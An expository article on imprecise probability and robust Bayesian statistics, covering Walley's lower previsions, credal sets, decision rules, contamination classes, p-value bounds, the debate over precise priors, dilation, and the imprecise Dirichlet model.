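# Imprecise probability and robust Bayesian statistics as models of an ideal reasoner

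## What is an imprecise probability, and how does a reasoner learn and choose with one?

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory and statistics for reasoners who cannot put a single number on every uncertain event. An ordinary forecaster might give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3, while an imprecise model might give it a range from 0.2 to 0.5, which represents a set of probability distributions instead of one. SIPTA, the field's learned society, traces the idea to George Boole in the mid-nineteenth century. Its modern form owes most to the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. James Berger's robust Bayesian analysis, a related tradition, also uses sets of distributions, mainly to check how much a conclusion depends on the one distribution a statistician chose.

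The field is small. The Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (SIPTA) had roughly 150 members after its fourteenth symposium, held in Bielefeld in July 2025 (Dąbrowska, *Report on ISIPTA 2025*, 2025). The symposium, ISIPTA, has taken place every odd-numbered year since 1999. Two books from 2014 explain the theory at length: *Lower Previsions*, by Matthias Troffaes and Gert de Cooman, and *Introduction to Imprecise Probabilities*, by Thomas Augustin and colleagues.

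### One fair price

The reasoner of ordinary Bayesian statistics holds one probability distribution $P$ over $\Omega$, the set of ways the world could turn out. Before any data arrive, $P$ is the prior. When the reasoner learns that an event $B$ has happened, Bayes' rule replaces the probability of any other event $A$ with

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\cap B)}{P(B)},$$

and the new distribution is the posterior. Choices come from the same distribution. Each option amounts to a gamble, an uncertain reward $X(\omega)$ whose size depends on which state $\omega$ is the actual one, and the reasoner takes the option with the highest expected utility, $E_P(X)=\sum_\omega P(\omega)X(\omega)$.

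The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability in terms of prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A reasoner whose probability for rain is 0.3 will buy the ticket at any price below 0.3, sell it at any price above 0.3, and be indifferent at 0.3. De Finetti required his ideal agent to name a single such price for every event, as Vicig and Seidenfeld explain in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (2011). He also required the prices to be consistent, meaning that no finite combination of bets the agent accepts may be certain to lose money. Almost all the familiar laws of probability follow from these two requirements.

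In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, Walley (1996) accepted those laws, provided the reasoner can supply a precise number for every event. He objected to the assumption of a single price, which he called the "Bayesian dogma of precision". The statistician Cedric Smith had already let an agent name two prices for a bet and decline to trade at prices between them, and Peter Williams had worked out a theory of such prices in 1975. Walley's book developed the idea into a general system.

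### Two prices

In Walley's theory, a reasoner has a lower prevision $\underline{P}(X)$ for a gamble $X$, which is the highest price the reasoner would pay for it, and an upper prevision $\overline{P}(X)$, which is the lowest price at which the reasoner would sell it. "Prevision" is de Finetti's word for a fair price or expectation. Strictly, the two prices are limits, since the reasoner buys at any price below the first and sells at any price above the second. Selling $X$ for 5 changes the reasoner's wealth exactly as buying $-X$ for $-5$ does, so $\overline{P}(X)=-\underline{P}(-X)$, and the theory can be developed using lower previsions alone. When $X$ is a ticket that pays 1 if $A$ happens and nothing otherwise, its lower and upper previsions are the lower and upper probabilities of $A$. At prices between the two, the model leaves the reasoner's behaviour open.

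In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda illustrates the limits of that freedom with a game-show contestant, Jack, who will draw one ball from an urn. Jack may buy or sell prizes whose value in euros depends on the ball's colour.

| Prize | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| $f_3$ | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

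Suppose Jack will pay 5,000 for $f_1$ and 5,500 for $f_2$. Together he spends 10,500, and the two prizes together never bring in more than 10,000. He loses whatever ball comes out. The condition of avoiding sure loss excludes this. For every finite collection of gambles,

$$\sup_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0,$$

so that at least one state of the world lets the reasoner break even, or come as close to it as one likes.

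Now suppose Jack cuts his price for $f_2$ to 4,000 and adds that he will sell $f_2$ only for more than 6,000. No opponent can bleed him dry any longer, but the prices still don't fit together. Buying $f_1$ for 5,000 leaves him 5,000 up on green, level on red and 5,000 down on black, and he has said he is willing to do that. Selling $f_2$ for 5,000 would leave him 5,000 up on green, level on red and only 4,000 down on black. This is never worse and sometimes better, so he should already be willing to sell $f_2$ at anything above 5,000. Walley's condition of coherence rules out such slips: no combination of other transactions that the reasoner accepts may imply a better price than the stated one. In symbols, for all gambles $f_0,\dots,f_n$ and all non-negative integers $n$ and $m$,

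$$\sup_{\omega}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\bigr]-m\bigl[f_0(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_0)\bigr]\Bigr)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Setting $m=0$ recovers the condition of avoiding sure loss. If the reasoner has prices for a whole linear space of gambles, coherence reduces to three axioms: $\underline{P}(X)$ is at least the worst payoff of $X$; doubling the stakes doubles the price; and $\underline{P}(X+Y)\ge\underline{P}(X)+\underline{P}(Y)$. Only the third axiom differs for de Finetti's reasoner, for whom it is an equality. The inequality can be strict because two gambles can hedge each other, which makes the pair worth more to a cautious buyer than the two bought separately.

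The same reasoning extends prices to new gambles. Jack has never considered $f_3$. What must he pay for it, given that he will pay 5,000 for $f_1$ and 4,000 for $f_2$? Natural extension is the highest price that those commitments force on him:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\sup\Bigl\{\mu:\ f-\mu\ \ge\ \sum_{i}\lambda_i\bigl[f_i-\underline{P}(f_i)\bigr]\ \text{for some}\ \lambda_i\ge 0\Bigr\}.$$

Natural extension gives $f_3$ a price of 2,800. At that price Jack loses 800 on green, gains 200 on red and gains 1,200 on black. He already accepts a fifth share of $f_2$ at a fifth of its price, which would lose him 800 on green and gain him 200 on red and 1,000 on black, so the $f_3$ deal is at least as good on every colour. Any other coherent set of prices that respects Jack's commitments puts $f_3$ at 2,800 or higher, and a higher price would need a judgement about the urn that he has not made.

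Coherence is a fairly weak requirement, because a reasoner's prices can be consistent with one another without reflecting the evidence. For example, someone who has counted the balls in the urn is still coherent if they refuse to pay more for any prize than its worst payoff. Miranda reports that Walley himself thought coherence arguably too weak to capture everything that rational reasoning requires.

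### From prices to a set of distributions

Prices and sets of distributions turn out to be two descriptions of one thing. Given a lower prevision $\underline{P}$, collect every probability distribution whose expected values respect all the stated prices:

$$\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})=\{P:\ E_P(X)\ge\underline{P}(X)\ \text{for every priced gamble}\ X\}.$$

The envelope theorem states that $\underline{P}$ is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of this set, meaning that $\underline{P}(X)=\min\{E_P(X):P\in\mathcal{M}(\underline{P})\}$ for every priced gamble. The set is closed and convex, and is usually called a credal set. Closed convex sets of distributions correspond one-to-one with coherent lower previsions on all gambles. For example, by agreeing to pay 5,000 for $f_1$, Jack accepts only distributions with $10{,}000\,p_{\text{green}}+5{,}000\,p_{\text{red}}\ge 5{,}000$. Since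 the three probabilities sum to 1, this means he judges green at least as probable as black.

De Finetti's reasoner is the special case in which the set has one member. The set of all distributions is the other extreme. It represents complete ignorance and makes the lower prevision of every gamble equal to its worst payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion, and the reasoner believes what all the members agree on. The committee is only an analogy. Walley treats the reasoner's prices for gambles as more basic than the set, and his account doesn't require assuming that one of the distributions is right.

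Summarising the set of distributions by an interval for each event can lose information. Walley (1999) illustrates this with a football match in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*. A fan judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle with corners at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ for win, draw and loss. Over that triangle, the probability of a win ranges from 1/3 to 1/2, a draw from 1/4 to 1/2 and a loss from 0 to 1/3. But those three intervals also allow $(\tfrac13,\tfrac12,\tfrac16)$, where a draw is more probable than a win, which the fan had ruled out. A gamble that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw therefore has a lower prevision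 of 0 for the triangle and −1/6 for the intervals. If the fan then hears that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 for the triangle and 2/5 for the intervals. This is why Walley built his theory on gambles rather than on the probabilities of events.

### Learning from a test

To learn, the reasoner applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and keeps the results. Walley derived this from prices. The conditional lower prevision $\underline{P}(X\mid B)$ is the most the reasoner would pay for $X$ after learning only that $B$ has happened. Coherence with the earlier prices then fixes it as the one number $x$ that solves

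$$\underline{P}\bigl(B\,(X-x)\bigr)=0,$$

where $B$ counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The gamble inside the brackets is a purchase of $X$ at price $x$ with a full refund if $B$ fails to occur. Walley calls the equation the generalized Bayes rule. It has a unique solution whenever the lower probability of $B$ is above zero. When that lower probability is zero, the earlier prices may not settle the new ones.

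Consider a medical test that detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of the people who don't. A doctor puts the probability that a patient has the disease somewhere between 0.09 and 0.19. The test comes back positive. With $X$ a ticket that pays 1 if the patient is ill, the refundable purchase gains $1-x$ if the patient is ill and tests positive, and loses $x$ if the patient is healthy and tests positive. At prior $p$ its expected value is

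$$0.9\,p\,(1-x)-0.05\,(1-p)\,x.$$

This expression rises with $p$, so it is lowest at $p=0.09$. Setting it to zero there gives the lower probability, $x=0.081/0.1265\approx 0.64$. The same calculation with $p=0.19$ gives the upper probability, $0.171/0.2115\approx 0.81$. The doctor's range of probabilities therefore changes from 0.09–0.19 to about 0.64–0.81.

A positive result is 18 times as likely from an ill patient as from a healthy one (0.9 against 0.05), so it multiplies both ends of the prior odds by 18. This widens the interval for the probability from 0.10 to 0.17, even though the doctor has learned something. A negative result would have narrowed the interval, to between 0.01 and 0.024. A second positive result would also narrow it, to between 0.97 and 0.99, provided the two tests err independently, because the odds would be multiplied by 18 again.

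This kind of learning fails if the doctor starts from complete ignorance, with every prior from 0 to 1 in the set. The odds then run from zero to infinity, and multiplying them by eighteen leaves that range unchanged, so no number of tests would narrow it. Walley accepted this as a fair consequence of claiming to know nothing, and recommended nearly vacuous priors, such as his imprecise Dirichlet model for counts.

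The doctor still has to decide whether to treat. If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 0.5, it is worthwhile under every distribution in the set. If the threshold is 0.7, it is worthwhile under some distributions but not others.

### Choosing when the set disagrees

Three rules for such cases are common in the literature. Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Maximality rejects an option only if some single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility keeps an option only if it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. With a single distribution, all three rules select the options that maximise expected utility, but with more than one they can select different options.

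Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility can disagree, as an example with a coin shows. The reasoner knows that the coin's probability of heads, $p$, differs from 0.5 by more than 0.05, but not in which direction or by how much. Three bets are on offer, each with a prize of 1: heads, tails, or a fair twenty-sided die that wins on 12 or higher, a probability of 0.45. Since $p$ could be close to 0 or close to 1, heads and tails each have a worst case near 0, so Γ-maximin picks the die. Maximality also permits the die, because neither heads nor tails beats it for every $p$ (heads is worse than the die when $p$ is small, for example). E-admissibility forbids the die, because for any $p$ the better of heads and tails wins with probability at least 0.5, so the die is not the best bet under any distribution in the set.

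A precise Bayesian is in the same position, because no single value of $p$ makes the die the right choice. Yet the die can look like a sensible bet to someone who knows so little about the coin. If it is sensible, no single probability for heads can represent the reasoner's state of mind, which is an argument for using a set of probabilities instead.

The reasoner could, however, toss a fair coin to choose between heads and tails. This wins with probability $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=0.5$ for every $p$, which beats the die under every distribution in the set. When this option is available, all three rules reject the die.

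The pattern does not depend on the extreme ignorance in this example. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the rules on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The expected gains below follow from the paper's payoffs.

| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain, lowest to highest | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
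| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Γ-maximin, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | none |

Option 5, which pays a fixed amount, is in the same position as the die. It has the best worst case, and no single alternative beats it under every distribution in the set, but it is not the best option under any of them. A lottery again does better, since taking option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected gain of 2.4 whichever way the coin falls, which is more than option 5 pays. Troffaes proves that no such mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution in the set, and that maximality and E-admissibility coincide once the reasoner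 may randomise freely. He counts this in favour of E-admissibility, though he thinks the right rule depends on what the decision maker wants from it. Γ-maximin nearly always selects a single option, even under complete ignorance, which is convenient but hides how little the evidence settles.

All of this depends on an assumption that Troffaes states at the outset: the state of the world does not depend on the choice. The assumption fails if someone sets the unfair coin after seeing which side the reasoner has bet on. Tossing a fair coin to pick the side then gives no protection, because the opponent can wait for the result and set the unfair coin against it. The mixture guarantees its 0.5 only if the opponent has to commit before the toss. Otherwise both heads and tails lose, and the die is the best bet.

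But a precise Bayesian can now say so too. A single distribution can cover both how the coin lands and how that depends on the bet. A reasoner with such a distribution conditions on its own action, finds that the probability of winning is 0 given a bet on heads, 0 given a bet on tails and 0.45 given the die, and takes the die. As a defender of sets can object, the reasoner no longer has one probability for heads, but a different one for each bet. This is because it has dropped the assumption that the bet doesn't affect the coin, which the three rules also relied on in the original example. So the coin example is a weaker case against precision than it first appears.

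Suspicion that the game is rigged moves the disagreement to the probability of rigging. A precise reasoner who only suspects rigging must assign it a single probability $q$. If heads and tails are otherwise equally likely, each wins with probability $(1-q)/2$, and the die is the better bet exactly when $q$ exceeds 0.1. A reasoner whose evidence leaves $q$ anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3 again has a set of distributions. This time the die is the best bet under some of them, so even E-admissibility allows it.

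## Would an ideal reasoner hold one prior or a set of them?

Robust Bayesian analysis counts an answer as good only if it roughly matches the posterior answer under any reasonable prior and any reasonable sampling model (the assumed link between the unknown quantity and the data). Berger stated this standard in 1986, and Lavine (1987) quotes it in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*. Berger's programme shares most of its mathematics with Walley's theory, but the two differ on what the set of distributions means.

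### Checking an answer against a class of priors

The best-known way to build the set is the ε-contamination class, which Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied in detail. The statistician states a base prior $\pi_0$ and a number $\varepsilon$ for how much error in it seems possible. The class is then

$$\Gamma=\{(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\,q\;:\;q\ \text{any distribution}\}.$$

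To bound the posterior probability of a hypothesis $A$, write $f(x\mid\theta)$ for the probability of the data $x$ if the unknown quantity is $\theta$, $m_0$ for the probability that the base prior as a whole gave to the data, and $P_0(A\mid x)$ for the base prior's posterior. Then

$$\underline{P}(A\mid x)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0\,P_0(A\mid x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0+\varepsilon\,\sup_{\theta\notin A}f(x\mid\theta)},$$

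$$\overline{P}(A\mid x)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0\,P_0(A\mid x)+\varepsilon\,\sup_{\theta\in A}f(x\mid\theta)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m_0+\varepsilon\,\sup_{\theta\in A}f(x\mid\theta)}.$$

We get the lower bound by putting all the stray weight on the value outside $A$ that best fits the data, and the upper bound by putting it all on the best-fitting value inside $A$.

The doctor's range of 0.09 to 0.19 in the medical-test example is a class of this kind, with a base prior of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Under the base prior, a positive test has probability $m_0=0.135$ and gives a posterior of 2/3. The formulas give a lower bound of $0.081/(0.1215+0.005)\approx0.64$ and an upper bound of $(0.081+0.09)/(0.1215+0.09)\approx0.81$, the same interval as before.

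Sometimes such a bound is enough. Berger (2019), in *Encounters with Imprecise Probabilities*, imagines a climate forecast for 2040 that is normal with mean 30 and standard deviation 2, and a 20% chance that the science behind it is completely wrong. The probability of a temperature below 34 is then at least $0.8\times0.977\approx0.78$, whatever the temperature would be if the science is wrong.

The width of the posterior interval depends on the data as well as the class. Suppose the base prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, there is one measurement with a standard error of 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the measurement is 0, the central 95% interval of the base posterior has a posterior probability of at least 0.90 under every prior in the class. If the measurement is 4, that lower bound falls to 0.10. Such a measurement is very unlikely under the base prior, so $m_0$ is small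 and the contamination dominates both formulas. A robust Bayesian would take this as a warning to re-examine the prior.

Some of that width comes from priors that nobody would hold, such as one with a spike exactly where the data fell. Berger and Berliner therefore also considered narrower classes, such as one that allows only symmetric, single-peaked contaminations. Lavine instead bounded the prior density from below and above. In one of his examples, the density for an unknown success rate may lie anywhere between half and twice the uniform density. The probability that the next trial succeeds then ranges from 0.33 to 0.67 before any data, and from 0.44 to 0.56 after ten successes and ten failures.

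### What a p-value of 0.05 can show

In 1987 Berger and Thomas Sellke applied this approach to significance tests. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect, and scientists commonly announce a discovery when it is 0.05 or less. If the estimate of an effect $\theta$ is normally distributed, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 means that the estimate lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. They considered every prior that gives the null hypothesis, $\theta=0$, a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half over the non-zero effects in any way.

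The prior least favourable to the null puts that whole half on the estimated effect. Even then, the Bayes factor (the probability of the data under the null divided by their probability under the alternative) is $e^{-1.96^2/2}\approx0.146$. At even prior odds, the null's posterior probability is therefore at least $0.146/1.146\approx0.128$. The same calculation gives a higher bound for more plausible classes of priors.

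| Priors allowed for a non-zero effect | Lowest Bayes factor for the null | Lowest posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Symmetric about zero | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Symmetric, with a single peak at zero | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Normal, centred on zero | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Berger's 2019 talk gives a quick lower bound on the Bayes factor, $-e\,p\ln p$, for any p-value under $1/e$. The bound assumes a mild condition on how p-values are distributed when the null is false, and it is also about 0.41 at $p=0.05$.

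Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, counts this as one of rather few cases where the class of all distributions yields a useful conclusion. But the class doesn't contain quite all distributions, because it fixes the null's prior probability at 1/2. With a prior of 0.1, the null's lowest posterior probability would be 0.016. Whatever the null's prior, a result at $p=0.05$ multiplies the odds of a real effect by at most about 7. The method doesn't pin down the posterior, since priors that spread the alternative over enormous effects push the null's probability towards 1, but the conclusion is firm because it needs only the lower bound on that probability.

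### A class of reasonable priors, or a reasonable class?

Pericchi distinguishes two ways to read a set of priors. On the first, which Berger's tradition follows in building its classes, each prior is a candidate for the reasoner's own and must be sensible on its own. On the second, the set as a whole is the belief, and its upper and lower probabilities are what matter. No prior in the set is privileged, and individual priors need not be sensible.

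An example from Pericchi and Walley shows how much this changes. Someone measures a quantity $\theta$ about whose location they know nothing. The set contains every double-exponential prior (two exponential tails back to back) with standard deviation $\tau$, wherever its centre $\mu$ lies:

$$\pi(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\sqrt2}{\tau}\,|\theta-\mu|\Bigr),\qquad -\infty<\mu<\infty.$$

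Before any data, the expected value of $\theta$ could be anything. After $n$ readings with standard error $\sigma$ each, every posterior mean lies within $\sqrt2\,\sigma^2/(n\tau)$ of the average reading. With $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=2$, this bound is 0.71 after one reading and 0.07 after ten. A robust Bayesian would exclude a prior centred on a million, because it would be an absurd opinion about most quantities. On the second interpretation, that prior belongs in the set, because without priors centred everywhere the set would not represent ignorance of the location.

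The two kinds of set also respond differently to surprising data. A contamination class widens when the data conflict with its base prior, as it did with the measurement of 4 above. Pericchi and Walley's class is unchanged by a shift in location, so no measurement can conflict with it.

### Would unlimited thought make the prior precise?

If each member is a candidate, a reasoner with more time would presumably narrow the candidates down to one. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, wrote in this spirit. *On "Encouters with Imprecise Probabilities" by Jim Berger* (Holmes, 2019) quotes a passage in which he described personal probability as an idealization of one's own standard of behaviour that often fits imperfectly, leaving "an aura of vagueness" around many judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has defended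 the stronger claim that evidence always supports a precise probability and that only limited computing power excuses real people from having one.

Walley objected to the "dogma of precision" on the grounds that evidence can be too scarce to determine a single probability, however good people are at introspection. Suppose a reasoner is asked for the probability that the first ball from an urn of coloured balls will be red, with no further information about the balls. Extra time would not help, because there is no evidence to analyse. In his 1991 book, Walley wrote that reasoning, "no matter how clever or thorough", cannot be expected to reveal a most probable hypothesis when there is little or no information.

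The philosopher Mark Kaplan took the same side. He accepted that humans may be unable to reach an ideal, but objected that precision is the wrong ideal, because someone who assigns a number to every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". Isaac Levi distinguished a person who has a definite degree of belief but cannot read it off accurately from one whose state of belief is indeterminate, even though they see it perfectly well. The two conditions look alike from outside, but only the first disappears with better introspection. According to the retrospective *Isaac Levi* (2019), Levi also distinguished commitments, which are normative ideals, from performances. On his view, therefore, even an ideal reasoner can have indeterminate probabilities.

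If a precise reasoner represents ignorance by giving equal ranges equal probability, the result depends on how the quantity is described. Climate scientists, for example, can describe the same process by how long ice stays in a cloud or by the rate at which it falls, and one is the inverse of the other. Suppose the residence time lies between 1 and 4 in some unit. If equal ranges of time are equally probable, the probability that it exceeds 2 is 2/3. If equal ranges of the rate, which runs from 1/4 to 1, are equally probable, that probability is 1/3. Jon Williamson, who defends precise probabilities, replies that the choice of description itself encodes evidence. That may be so in some cases, but a reasoner with no grounds for preferring times to rates still can't justify choosing between 2/3 and 1/3.

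Subjective Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition can grant the point. They hold that a consistent reasoner may adopt any prior that the evidence allows, so the number does not have to come from the evidence. The disagreement seems to be about whether every feature of an ideal reasoner's belief needs support from evidence. If it does, a reasoner with thin evidence should hold a set of priors, even with unlimited computation. If consistency is enough, the reasoner may hold a single prior, though nothing shows that it must. Beyond consistency, Schoenfield's view needs a rule that assigns one number to any body of evidence, and the example of the cloud shows how hard such a rule is to find.

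Berger's position is more practical. In a 2019 talk, he argued that almost all real-world probabilities are imprecise, as are losses and models, and mocked a chance of rain stated to 22 decimal places. He took no side there on what a reasoner with unlimited time to reflect would believe. Ryan Martin, a statistician at Purdue University, goes further in *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models* (2026), calling imprecision an obligation for anyone who wants reliable, probability-like statements about unknowns from data. His argument rests on reliability rather than on matching belief to thin evidence, so it could succeed even if Walley's fails.

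### Good's prior over priors

The statistician Jack Good handled imprecision another way, by putting a probability distribution over the candidate priors. Berger's talk presents this as one of two ways to use the same set of priors. A statistician can report what holds for every prior in the set, which Berger calls the gold standard where it is possible, or average over the priors with a higher-level prior. Berger finds the first "sometimes very effective" and the second "usually very effective".

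For a single patient, the second route makes no difference to the doctor, because a uniform distribution over priors from 0.09 to 0.19 gives the same results as the single prior 0.14. Either way, a positive test raises the probability of disease to about 0.75. With a thousand patients from the same population, the distribution over priors starts to matter. The share of positive tests should be near 13% if the disease rate is 0.09 and near 21% if it is 0.19, so the doctor can use the data to update the prior itself. Berger gives an example from genetics. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium put the prior odds of a true gene–disease association at 1 in 100,000, said that this might be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and then ignored the uncertainty. Good would have treated the rate as an unknown with its own distribution and used the many tests in such a study to update it.

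Mathematically, this is still one overall prior. Good's defence was that conclusions are much less sensitive to choices at the higher level. Berger illustrates the benefit of the higher level with a device that works only if all its components work, where each component's reliability is known only to within an interval. Multiplying the endpoints puts the device's reliability between 0.4 and 0.98, a range Berger calls "probably useless". Uniform distributions over the intervals give a 95% range of 0.91 to 0.94, as does the set of all symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

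Most of that improvement comes from assuming that the components' reliabilities are independent, so that errors in different components tend to cancel. If one bad batch of metal had weakened all of them, the device's reliability could be near 0.4 after all, and the original intervals don't show which case holds. Holmes adds that a uniform distribution over a rain probability between 0.75 and 0.8 is not uniform over the log-odds, so the problem of the cloud recurs one level up. *Let's Be Imprecise in Order to Be Precise* (Gong and Meng, 2021) reports that Good thought probabilities of higher types can be expressed only as fuzzy inequalities and quickly lose practical importance.

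### Is the set worth the trouble?

Dennis Lindley, a leading advocate of single-prior Bayesian statistics, objected that sets of probabilities add needless complication. They do add complication, because a doctor who cannot say whether the prior is 0.12 or 0.13 may find it no easier to say why the lower limit should be 0.09 and not 0.08. Sets also make computation harder. Berger says the full analysis over the set cannot be carried out for one common family of hierarchical models, and he recommends a carefully chosen higher-level prior instead.

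Walley partly answered the objection about endpoints by treating most imprecise models as incomplete descriptions of a person's dispositions. If the doctor would in fact pay 0.09, a lower limit of 0.08 is incomplete but still accurate, whereas a single probability of 0.08 would be wrong. The amount of computation matters to a working statistician but not to a reasoner with unlimited computing power. For that reasoner, Lindley's objection holds only if the word "needless" is justified.

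A set of priors can leave two options unranked, but so can other features of a problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, ISIPTA symposium) models a robot that may act, do nothing, or defer to a human who can switch it off. The robot holds one precise prior over what the human wants, but some options are incomparable because the human cannot tell two similar outcomes apart or has several conflicting goals. The robot then compares options by maximality or E-admissibility. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, and a single prior can represent that uncertainty. A set of priors is therefore justified only if the beliefs themselves are indeterminate, as Walley and Levi claim.

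### Dilation

Toss a fair coin, and separately toss a coin of unknown bias whose probability of heads, $p$, could be anything from 0 to 1. A friend who has seen both reports only that they match. Both show heads with probability $p/2$ and both show tails with probability $(1-p)/2$, so

$$P(\text{fair coin heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{p/2}{p/2+(1-p)/2}=p.$$

The friend's report widens the fair coin's probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the friend had reported a mismatch, the probability would have been $1-p$, which also covers the whole interval. This effect, in which the interval widens whichever report the friend gives, is called dilation.

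The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that this discredits sets of probabilities. A reasoner who knows today that tomorrow's probability will be the interval from 0 to 1, whichever report comes, should apparently hold that interval today. The change also affects decisions. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if the fair coin shows heads costs 0.4. Before the report, its expected profit is 0.1. After either report, the expected profit ranges from −0.4 to 0.6, and a reasoner who follows Γ-maximin turns the ticket down. A reasoner who foresees this would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the report. A precise reasoner who thinks the second coin equally likely to land either way stays at 1/2 and doesn't have this problem.

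One reply is that the report is relevant unless $p$ is exactly 1/2, which the reasoner has no reason to believe. If $p$ is 0.9, a match is good evidence for heads, and if $p$ is 0.1, it is equally good evidence for tails. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, give an example where the widening is easier to accept. A trial assigns two patients to two treatments at random, one each. Because of the randomisation, each patient has a probability of 1/2 of improving more than the other, whichever treatment is better. Once the doctors reveal who got which treatment, the randomisation no longer justifies 1/2, and someone who knows nothing about the treatments has no basis for any particular number.

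White also treats the interval as the whole belief. Every distribution in the set gives $p$ after a match and $1-p$ after a mismatch. These average to 1/2, so each distribution's current probability for the coin equals its expected future probability. The two posterior sets differ, even though both produce the same interval for the fair coin. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that the width of an interval is a poor measure of how much evidence it is based on, which weakens one common argument for using intervals.

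In *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, Fischer (2025) instead defines a degree of belief by a fundamental prior and the total evidence at a given time, not as a revision of an earlier belief. On that view, the move from a narrow interval to a wide one is much less strange, though the wide interval remains.

Others have considered changing the updating rule. Dempster's rule, from the theory of belief functions, keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability. Suppose the reasoner doesn't assume that the two coins are independent. Distributions in which the second coin always lands the same way as the first then make a match certain, and keeping only those leaves the fair coin's probability of heads at 1/2. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, discuss a milder version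 that keeps every distribution whose probability for the evidence is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest. With $\alpha=0.8$, the fair coin's probability of heads ends up between 0.375 and 0.625. But neither version helps in the original example, where the tosses are independent, because every value of $p$ gives a match the same probability, 1/2, and so neither version discards any distributions.

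Such rules are also incoherent in Walley's sense. In *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, a comment on Gong and Meng's article, Wheeler (2021) therefore favours keeping the generalized Bayes rule. He traces dilation to mistakenly treating events as independent when the set includes distributions in which they are not. Gong and Meng replied that this rule's failure to learn from total ignorance is as serious a flaw as incoherence. They concluded that no rule meets every sensible requirement and that choosing one takes judgement.

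Wheeler blames the decision rule for the reluctance to hear free information, and the ticket example gives him some support. Γ-maximin forbids buying the ticket after the report, but maximality and E-admissibility permit it, so a reasoner who uses either of them can carry out the original plan and lose nothing by hearing the report. However, neither rule requires the reasoner to carry out the plan, and Wheeler concedes that no single decision rule is best in every respect.

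## Does a set of priors protect a reasoner whose assumptions are wrong?

A Bayesian analysis can go wrong in its prior or in its sampling model. The doctor in the medical-test example gets the prior wrong by assuming that about 10% of patients have the disease when 30% do, and gets the sampling model wrong by assuming that the test gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people when it does so in 8%. Enough data usually correct a bad prior, so the concern is how much it misleads the reasoner in the meantime. A wrong sampling model may go uncorrected however much data the reasoner collects, because the reasoner uses that model to interpret the data.

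### Learning from near-ignorance

The imprecise Dirichlet model is the standard set of priors for someone who knows almost nothing about how common different categories are. Walley introduced it in 1996 with a bag of coloured marbles. A single Dirichlet prior consists of a guess $t_k$ at each colour's share and a strength $s$, the number of observations that the guess is worth. After $n$ draws, $a_k$ of them of colour $k$, the probability that the next marble has colour $k$ is $(a_k+s\,t_k)/(n+s)$. The imprecise model fixes $s$ and admits every possible guess, so the lower and upper probabilities are

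$$\frac{a_k}{n+s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a_k+s}{n+s}.$$

Before any draw, the probability of red lies anywhere between 0 and 1. After six draws with one red, it lies between 0.14 and 0.29 if $s=1$. These bounds are the same whether the reasoner distinguishes two colours or ten, whereas a uniform prior gives red a probability of 0.25 with two colours and 0.125 with ten after the same draws.
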